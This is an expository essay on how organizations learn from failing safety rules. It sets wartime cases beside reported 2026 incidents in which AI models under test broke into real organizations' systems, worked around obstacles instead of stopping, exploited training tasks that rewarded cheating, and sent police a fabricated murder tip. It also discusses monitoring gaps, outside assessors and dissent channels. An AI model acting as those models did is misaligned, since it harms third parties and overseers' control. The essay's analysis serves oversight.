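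Peirse himself had estimated in October 1940 that only one in three aircraft attacked the main target on shorter trips, and one in five on longer ones. The air force had figures about as bad as Butt's for ten months before his report, yet it kept ordering precise attacks at night. Butt added evidence that did not depend on the crews, and his report reached someone who could demand an answer.

In September 1941 Bomber Command set up an Operational Research Section, which Peirse had requested the month before. Its scientists combined crew reports, photographs and damage surveys to find out which methods worked, and its head could speak to the commander-in-chief at any time. It had 36 staff by the end of 1942. A radio navigation aid called Gee came into use in March 1942, and the raids became more effective. The Butt report added urgency, but engineers were already developing Gee before it was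 written.

The report also contributed to a grimmer change. Crews could not find a railway yard in the dark, so the air force both improved their navigation and gave them bigger targets. In late September 1941 the Air Staff proposed destroying 43 German towns with a combined population of about 15 million. Evidence that a rule is failing doesn't settle what should replace it. Anthropic faced a similar choice when its tests of biological knowledge proved inconclusive.

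### Where an AI lab's front line is

A developer's front line includes its own researchers and engineers, the companies that build and run tests for its models, and outsiders whose computers the models reach. But often nobody is present while a model works. In the worst incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026, the model worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run, and the company learned months later what had happened from transcripts, the written records of what a model did. Much of the evidence that a developer's rules are failing is therefore in its log files, which makes filtering even more important than it was for an army.

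Failure is also harder for a developer to recognize than for an army, which can count its dead. If a developer's rules are meant to prevent a catastrophe and none has happened, the rules may be good or the company may have been lucky. The developer therefore has to use smaller signals. One is an incident, in which a model causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds. An incident that causes no serious harm is a near miss. Another signal is an alarm that a reviewer dismissed but that turned out to be correct.

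The most useful signal is probably behavior that pre-release tests failed to predict, because it casts doubt on every release decision that relied on those tests. After its own incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained both signs that it was simulated and signs that it was real. Developers can't learn from any of these signals how likely a catastrophe is, but they can learn that a particular safeguard doesn't work.

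### Anthropic's incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which began when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

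Three incidents happened during exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

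| Event | Detection | Report | Changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | August | Public on September 9 | Anthropic widens its search to 481 million transcripts |
| April onward: three models break into the systems of three organizations | July 24 | Notices to the organizations from July 27; public on July 30 | Anthropic halts its cyber tests on July 23, then adds live blocking and new rules for outside testers |
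| July 18: Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the police a false tip about a murder | By early October | Police on October 7; public on October 9 | Anthropic switches off live internet access for all internal tests |

Anthropic had held the evidence in its own files for up to three months in the April cases and about seven months in the January case. Bad news from a competitor finally prompted it to look, and it found the first three incidents within a day or so. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed anything, so a developer can't rely on complaints to learn of such failures.

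Anthropic had been checking most test transcripts only by reviewing a sample after the fact, which is a poor way to catch rare events. The three incidents took place in six runs. If a developer reviews a random 1 percent of its transcripts, it has about a 6 percent chance of seeing at least one of six bad runs. If it reviews 10 percent, the chance is 47 percent.

The July search also missed the January incident. The search covered only the runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, and the company was wrong about which runs those were, as it had been wrong about the exercises themselves. Anthropic found the incident only in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's involvement therefore helped to uncover a failure before METR had investigated anything.

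Anthropic then ran an automated scan of 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found no further cases as serious as the first four. Hunzeker and Harkness recommend this kind of filtering, and Anthropic did it on a scale that no intelligence staff could manage. However, the filter is not very independent when a company uses its own model to check its own models.

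Human reviewers can also filter out valid warnings. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed such warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. It suspects that the flawed tasks, which rewarded cheating, contributed to the incidents. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning.

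### What the models said and what they did

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend). Its main evidence was that the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

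Anthropic had meanwhile rerun the models from particular points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorized the attack. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing.

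The research model's case changed most. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. But the model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck. Butt had similarly used photographs to test bomber crews' claims against evidence that did not come from the crews. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made its models look worse. But the correction took about six weeks, and anyone who read only the July report would have come away with too favorable a view.

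Some of the changes of August 31 address the cause directly. Anthropic now asks outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to keep the tests off the internet by default and to check this before every test. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, since a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as statements about the environment, which may be false. In a rebuilt version of the Mythos 5 exercise, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5.

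### The false murder tip

The July 18 incident happened while Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic, not during a hacking exercise. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but that its instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

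Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the false tip when Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in their records, marked as spam and never sent to investigators. The spam filter kept the incident to a near miss, and Anthropic's safeguards had no part in that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says that the authorities criticized the company for taking two months to report the tip, though it actually took 81 days.

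The false tip predates the August changes, so it doesn't show that they failed. The delay is more worrying. By early September, Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for cases as serious as the break-ins. It considers the false tip much less serious, and a search for one kind of failure can easily miss another.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with cases in which Claude exploited a basic flaw on a server or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic says that these had minimal real-world effect, and that it has briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved. Like the models in the hacking exercises, the model in most of these cases met an obstacle and worked around it instead of stopping. This pattern is a good reason to report minor incidents, because a developer could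 see it in a harmless case before it led to a serious one.

### Why rivals repeat one another's failures

Other developers had the same problem. CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) that Meta had confirmed such a case, and in September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

The most likely explanation is that developers test their models in similar ways. They instruct a model to break into something, remove its usual safeguards, and rely on the test environment to contain it. As Anthropic points out, these exercises favor models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and developers run them many thousands of times, so a small flaw in the environment will eventually let a model out. Competition may make this worse by leaving less time to check the environment, but none of the accounts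 establishes that it did.

The failures disclosed between July and September may not all have happened in those months. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had published, and it then urged other labs to do the same. Some of the companies may have had such incidents in their files for a long time.

If one company's disclosure could do this much, labs would presumably benefit from sharing incidents routinely. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists sharing incidents and near misses among the forms of cooperation that fear of American antitrust law may discourage. The law forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against their harms. Most safety agreements might survive this test, but a company under commercial pressure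 may not want to take the legal risk. Federal guidelines used to describe which collaborations were unlikely to cause legal trouble, but the authorities withdrew them in December 2024.

Felstead proposes new guidelines that protect safety research, or an exemption like the one Congress created in 2015 for sharing information about cybersecurity threats. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators was one reason for this limit.

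Antitrust law better explains why companies haven't jointly paused than why they stay silent about incidents. A joint pause would be an agreement to limit what companies sell, which is the kind of agreement the law was written to prevent. A company that publishes a description of a failed test on its own isn't limiting sales or making an agreement with anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such descriptions without new legislation. A legal exemption would mainly help companies share details too sensitive to publish, such as an unrepaired flaw in a test environment.

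Ordinary self-interest probably matters more. A company that reports an incident embarrasses itself and helps its rivals. OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find its own problems, which was good for others but perhaps not for OpenAI. Allies have less of this problem. When the American Eighth Air Force wanted its own research section in 1942, Bomber Command's scientists trained its first members, and the two sections stayed in close contact throughout the war.

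Requiring every developer to report would spread the embarrassment more evenly. The requirement would also have to cover near misses, because a company that reports only serious harm will have little to report until it is too late to prevent that harm.

### Outside assessors

An independent assessor is an analyst or body that has access to the facts and to top decision-makers, and is free to reach unwelcome findings. Butt fit this description fairly well, since he did not work for Bomber Command, he had the photographs, and Cherwell could show his report to the prime minister.

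In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both brought outside assessors into their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described agreements with four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute also tests models from both companies.

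| Assessor | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Means of getting a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access much like an employee's | Nonprofit, there by agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Mainly publicity |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Outside organizations, there by agreement with OpenAI | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Mainly publicity |
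| UK AI Security Institute | Models with some safeguards removed for testing | Part of a government | Publishes its own findings | Publicity, and advice to a government that can propose laws |

METR's access at Anthropic is the broadest of these, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less. The agreed scope at OpenAI limits the assessment more seriously than the redactions do, because the worst problem may lie in a part of the company the assessors weren't asked to examine. The July search at Anthropic missed an incident for much the same reason.

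Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits in terms of access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR has to persuade Anthropic or embarrass it. Anthropic's rules provide one alternative, an outside review requested by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would at least give the findings to people with power over the company's leaders.

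METR also has a separate agreement to investigate the four break-ins. Anthropic gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must consent to an extension. Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs, but the company could still decline to extend an inquiry going badly for it.

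METR works inside both companies, so it might notice when one of them is about to repeat the other's mistake. How much it could say would depend on the confidentiality it had promised each of them. But both companies would share METR's blind spots. Relying on a single outside body has already caused trouble once, since the same partner had built the faulty exercises in all four of Anthropic's break-ins.

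Outside testing can also go wrong. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute publicly reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. It was right to publish the result, but assessors need the same precautions as the companies they assess.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is a good test of whether an assessor with this much access will criticize the company that granted it. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and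 was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers could not have discovered this and cannot check it, so they have to trust METR on this point much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR has less reason than Anthropic to be generous, though it presumably wants to keep its access.

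METR's review agreed that the risk was low, but its reasoning matters more than that conclusion. If the models were safe mainly because their capabilities were still limited, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic would then depend on the monitoring and tests that METR found inadequate.

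## Dissent: who can say that the rules are wrong, and what happens to them

Outside assessors see only what a company lets them see. Employees usually see more, but the company pays them and can dismiss them.

A dissent channel is a protected way for members of an organization to say that its rules or leaders are wrong. Suppose a developer may release any model that fails fewer than 5 percent of its safety tests. A tester who reports that a model failed 7 percent is applying the rule, which is routine reporting. If the model fails 3 percent and she argues that the tests are too easy to be informative, she is dissenting. If she takes the argument to a regulator or a newspaper, she becomes a whistleblower. She can also resign, with or without telling anyone why.

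People often can't dissent through routine reporting, because the person who receives the report may have written the rule they disagree with. Hunzeker and Harkness therefore want a "protected space for dissent" among the analysts who filter an army's reports.

### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the choice between voice, which is trying to change an organization from within, and exit, which is leaving it. He had been puzzled that the Nigerian railways stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for freight. He suggested that the trucks had taken away the customers who would have complained most. Public money let the railways manage without the lost revenue, so losing these customers put little pressure on them to improve.

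Resignations can make a safety team less cautious in a similar way. Suppose six of its ten members would vote to hold back a risky model. Four of the six resign in protest, and the company replaces them with people willing to take the job, only one of whom would vote to hold the model back. Only three of the ten members would now vote to hold it back.

Hirschman thought that exit could sometimes help voice. A manager has more reason to listen to someone who could leave, so complaints work best when leaving is possible but not too easy. Loyalty helps by keeping people in place long enough to complain. AI researchers can leave easily, since rival labs, nonprofits and governments all want them. If his theory applies here, their threats to leave are credible, but many of them won't spend years arguing. But employees waiting for company shares to vest (become theirs to keep) have a reason both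 to stay and to keep quiet.

### The convoy decision of 1917

In February 1917 Germany ordered its submarines to sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. In April they sank more than 850,000 tons of British, Allied and neutral shipping. Britain imported much of its food and could not have survived losses at that rate for long. The Admiralty already protected troops with convoys, groups of ships sailing together under escort, but it refused to use them for ordinary merchant shipping. In January it had advised against ships sailing together wherever submarines might attack.

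Some of the Admiralty's reasons were sensible. Destroyers were scarce, and the main battle fleet needed them. A convoy moves at the speed of its slowest ship and crowds the port when it arrives. Merchant captains told Admiral Sir John Jellicoe, the navy's professional head, that they doubted they could keep formation.

The admirals also mistakenly thought of a convoy as a bigger target. The ocean is so large that a submarine is hardly more likely to find 30 ships together than one ship alone, so grouping them cuts 30 chances of being found to little more than one. A submarine that does find the group also has to deal with its escort.

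Official weekly figures for British ports counted almost every vessel of more than 100 tons, including small coastal and cross-Channel ships, each time it arrived or departed. A coaster that called at five ports added five arrivals and five departures. The totals came to about 2,500 arrivals a week and about as many departures. The government published them partly to reassure neutral shipowners, since the losses looked small by comparison. The totals also seemed to rule out convoys, because with 20 ships in each convoy, 5,000 movements would have required 250 convoys a week, far more than the navy could escort.

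Commander Reginald Henderson worked in the Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Division, where he organized the escorted sailings that had carried coal to France since February. Submarines sank well under 1 percent of those ships. His work brought him into contact with the Ministry of Shipping, where an official named Norman Leslie helped him find out that 120 to 140 large ocean-going ships arrived each week and about as many departed. At 20 ships per convoy, that is 12 to 14 convoys a week.

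In the usual account, Henderson gave the figures to Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the War Cabinet, and to the prime minister, David Lloyd George, without telling his superiors. Secret contacts leave few documents, so this part of the story depends heavily on memoirs.

Lloyd George claimed much of the credit in his *War Memoirs*. The newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook later described him going to the Admiralty and taking the First Lord's chair, as if he had imposed convoys on the navy in person. The dates don't support this:

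- April 25: the War Cabinet agrees that Lloyd George will visit the Admiralty.
- April 26: Rear Admiral Alexander Duff, Henderson's chief, recommends a general convoy system because losses have jumped and the coal ships have been so safe.
- April 27: Jellicoe approves the recommendation.
- April 30: Lloyd George makes his visit.

Arthur Marder, in the fourth volume of *From the Dreadnought to Scapa Flow* (1969), rejected Lloyd George's version, and naval historians have mostly done the same since. The prospect of the visit may have hurried the admirals, though Duff denied it. The United States had also entered the war on April 6, which made more escorts likely. Historians disagree about how far the inflated shipping figures misled the Admiralty's own staff.

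The first trial convoy left Gibraltar on May 10 and arrived safely. By November, monthly losses were about a third of what they had been in April, though convoys were not the only reason.

Henderson had access to the data because his job required it, and he had a listener powerful enough to question the admirals. Such a listener had not been enough without the data. Lloyd George had discussed Hankey's February paper in favor of convoys with Jellicoe, but the Admiralty didn't change its policy. By late April the dissenters had better figures, but they could also point to the record of the coal ships and to far worse losses, so comparing February with April can't show how much the figures mattered.

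Henderson had no formal protection. A commander who went to politicians behind his chief's back could expect to ruin his career. Secrecy protected him, and he eventually became the admiral in charge of the navy's shipbuilding. But an organization can't count on officers taking that risk, and nobody knows how many others in Henderson's position kept quiet. Another weakness of secret advice is that the people it contradicts can't correct it. Henderson's figures were right, but Lloyd George might as easily have listened to an officer who was mistaken.

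Counting the wrong total could mislead an AI developer in the same way, though none of the naval historians draws this parallel. Anthropic's automated scan left only about 2 percent of hundreds of millions of transcripts to examine, so the full total made the review sound harder than it was. An employee who can show that a safeguard is practical may do more good than one who repeats that it is necessary.

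### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused risked losing vested shares, which could be most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign.

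Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision allowing it to. The company soon released former employees from their promise not to criticize it. While that promise was in force, they could leave but couldn't explain why, so the public and their former colleagues could learn little from their departures.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough, because these laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

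The letter asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to support open criticism and not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

Companies have done more to allow anonymous reporting than to protect employees who disclose confidential information publicly. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy with a hotline that takes anonymous reports. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets any employee use that policy to report possible violations of the framework or concerns about how the company applies it. In October 2024, Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if a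 report concerned the executive in charge of the policy. It also said that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public. Neither company promised to protect an employee who published confidential information as a last resort.

These channels are less useful to an employee who thinks the rules are wrong than to one who thinks the company has broken them. In February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, an employee who opposed the change had no violation to report, because the company was following its new policy. She could have objected in a meeting or written to an executive, but she would have been relying on the goodwill of the people she told.

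### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some employees of frontier developers legal protection as whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people but require less of companies.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, including former ones |
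| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, and security gaps that could let someone steal AI technology |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act |
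| Internal channel | Large developers must offer an anonymous one | No requirement |
| Main omissions | Contractors, most engineers and researchers, and disclosures to the press | Disclosures to the press |

The internal reporting channel is the most useful part of SB 53. A large developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and must tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter. Employees with a valid complaint can therefore reach people with the power to act on it, whom Henderson had to find for himself. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

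SB 53's narrowness is a serious weakness. Under the act, catastrophic risk means roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A report of a near miss like the false murder tip would probably not qualify unless it also revealed a violation of the act. An engineer outside the safety team may be the first to notice a danger but probably isn't a covered employee. Other California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but that doesn't help if the dangerous conduct is legal.

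Both texts leave out the press, understandably, because a leak could expose trade secrets or explain how to misuse a model. But the omission also lets a company discipline a leaker when outsiders can't tell whether it is protecting secrets or silencing a critic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI was right without knowing what the researchers disclosed and to whom.

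### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On September 8, 2026, he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

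Coxon thought the companies' safety work was real but inadequate to the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules. He told Mills (2026, *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

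This makes Coxon a poor fit for SB 53, since his job was to train models, he had no specific violation to report, and he addressed the public. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he is a better witness to how people there talked about the race than to how well the company's safeguards worked. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have started to vest, which is a good reason to think he was sincere, though he still held shares in OpenAI.

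Anthropic's replies were unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and gave a personal estimate of more than 10 percent for the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), reports that the company's official statement was more conventional and mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

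In paddo's view, the posts spread so widely because people still working at the companies confirmed them. Jan Leike gave a similar warning when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, but his post got about 6 million views, while Coxon's got 169 million within five days. Other events may also explain the attention, since OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer and *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. Still, paddo's explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a public resignation carries more weight if some of the people who agree with it stay at the company and say so.

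Coxon's effect on company policy is harder to judge. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that within days, several industry leaders said AI development needed to slow down. Amodei published his own plan four days after Coxon resigned, but he gave the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face break-in as his reasons.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He repeated in an interview for *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) that the "culture is broken".

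Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He wanted rigor closer to that of a nuclear plant. His objection applies to learning safety rules from incidents in general, which works only while the incidents are small enough to survive.

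OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. That may well be true, and the company had tightened its monitoring in August, but it hardly addresses Robinson's complaint that OpenAI strengthens its practices after something has gone wrong. A better reply would have named the failures that the safeguards must prevent the first time and explained how the company knows the safeguards will prevent them.

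### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, asked people who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies. He argues in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026) that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. On this view, a researcher who removes one dangerous behavior from a model may mainly be helping the company release it sooner.

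Bengio also distrusts the reasons people give themselves for staying, because for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race and decided to "put their head down" and make their own work as safe as they could. People who think this way can all behave conscientiously while their company does something most of them consider reckless.

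Leaving would also strengthen the alternatives. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and he writes that it lacks time and people. He therefore has an interest in people following his advice, though he presumably founded LawZero because he already believed it.

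The first argument for staying is that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, as Bengio concedes. Only they can search the company's transcripts, repair a flawed training task or object to a release before it happens. Leaving also doesn't protect them from a catastrophe, which would reach them wherever they worked. If the cautious people resign, the company will probably replace them with less cautious ones and continue.

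Hirschman made a version of this argument about officials who stayed in government while it pursued policies they opposed. The more dangerous the policies, the more important it is that some sensible people are still inside when the crisis comes. But he also saw how easily this becomes an excuse for staying, one that gets stronger as things get worse because there is more harm the official might prevent. Anyone who stays for this reason should decide in advance what would make them leave, and preferably tell someone else.

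Four kinds of evidence would help decide between the two arguments:

- How often objections change decisions. If a company published how many releases its safety staff had opposed and what happened to each, outsiders could see whether staying gives them influence. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, which Reuters reported, counts in favor of staying, but one case says little about how often this happens.
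- What happens after people leave. OpenAI added its competitor clause eleven months after Leike resigned, and it expanded its monitoring sixteen months after that. The first change fits the case for staying and the second doesn't, and other causes could explain both.
- Who replaces them, and whether the replacements object as often.
- Whether outsiders can do the same work. If LawZero or a university develops methods that the companies adopt, leaving costs little. If good safety research requires access to unreleased models, it costs a lot.

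Companies hold most of this evidence and haven't published it, so for now the answer depends mostly on the work a person does. Bengio's argument is strongest for people like Coxon, whose work makes models more capable. When they leave, the company loses some speed but very little caution. The argument is weakest for someone who can stop a release or who is the only person likely to notice a particular failure. Robinson falls somewhere between, because his reports gave him a view of every major launch, but writing them did not in itself give him the power to prevent one.

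Employees can also object publicly without resigning. The AI company employees who petitioned for an international slowdown kept their jobs and spoke as a group, which makes it harder to punish any one of them.

### When the company listens and still says no

Suppose a researcher at Anthropic agrees with Coxon but stays. She writes to the company's leaders that they should stop improving their models' capabilities for a year. They read her argument, discuss it with her and refuse.

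Their reasons might resemble those that Amodei (2026) gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down without stopping. He argues that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so delay could postpone those cures, and that not building it could leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

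These are real reasons, and the researcher has received more than most dissenters do. A dissent channel can't guarantee that the dissenter will win, because she may be wrong. If leaders had to accept every serious objection, a single cautious employee could stop the company, and a single reckless one could block a safeguard.

The US State Department has run a formal Dissent Channel since 1971. Diplomats can use it to challenge policy, the department's policy planning staff must reply, and the rules forbid retaliation. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that 23 diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used it in July 2021 to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August, and to urge a faster evacuation. The secretary of state, Antony Blinken, read their message, and the department took some further steps to evacuate Afghans. Kabul fell on August 15, before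 most of the people the diplomats were worried about had got out, even though the diplomats had relevant knowledge and a protected way to reach Blinken.

An army can ask an officer who has lost an argument to carry out the decision anyway, as Lossberg did at Arras. This is reasonable when the next battle will show who was right and the army can still change course. It is much less reasonable when the harm might happen only once, and a researcher who believes that her company is about to cause a catastrophe has little reason to help it test whether she is right.

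The people who overruled her may also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic's leaders would have to explain a year's pause to investors and would watch competitors overtake them. Even if they are sincere, they could overrate the arguments against a pause. The researcher should therefore be able to take her case to someone with less at stake. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the obvious candidate, since it doesn't run the company's products.

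Listening to dissent can also become a formality. Hirschman borrowed an example from James Thomson, a former official who had watched doubters in the Johnson administration argue against the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, listening politely but discounting their arguments because they were predictable. This let the doubters feel that they had done their duty and their colleagues feel that they had considered both sides.

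One way to guard against this is to record, at the time of the decision, what each side expects to happen and what would reopen the question. For example, Amodei worries in his own essay that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The researcher could ask Anthropic to test its models every month for the skills needed to do this, and to reconsider a pause if they acquire those skills before Anthropic has safeguards that an outside evaluator considers adequate.

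## Putting a lesson into practice: time, authority to stop and uniform procedures

An organization can learn that a rule is failing, agree with the people who say so, and still carry on as before. To change what people do, it needs time to teach them, someone with the power to stop unsafe work, and procedures that every team has to follow. The US Navy was short of all three when it began to fly jets from aircraft carriers in the late 1940s, and it was in a hurry because it had two rivals.

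### The US Navy's move to jets

One rival was the Soviet Union, which had captured German research on jet aircraft. If it built a fast jet bomber, the Navy's propeller fighters might not be able to protect their carriers. The other was the US Air Force, whose leaders believed that atomic bombs and long-range bombers had made naval aviation irrelevant. In April 1949 the secretary of defense canceled a very large carrier that the Navy wanted for its own nuclear bombers. Senior admirals protested before Congress that October, and the secretary later fired the head of the Navy. Congress approved a new large carrier in 1951, but the Navy still needed a jet that could deliver a nuclear weapon.

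*The U.S. Navy's Transition to Jets* (Rubel, 2010), by a retired naval aviator, describes how the Navy responded by ordering designs from several companies at once, hoping that at least one would work, and by putting models into production before test pilots had finished flying them. Twenty-two Navy fighters made their first flights between 1945 and 1959, compared with five in the next 46 years. In 1946 nobody knew that a fast jet needed ejection seats or backup hydraulic systems. The Navy found out by flying each model, and it fixed some of the faults in the next one.

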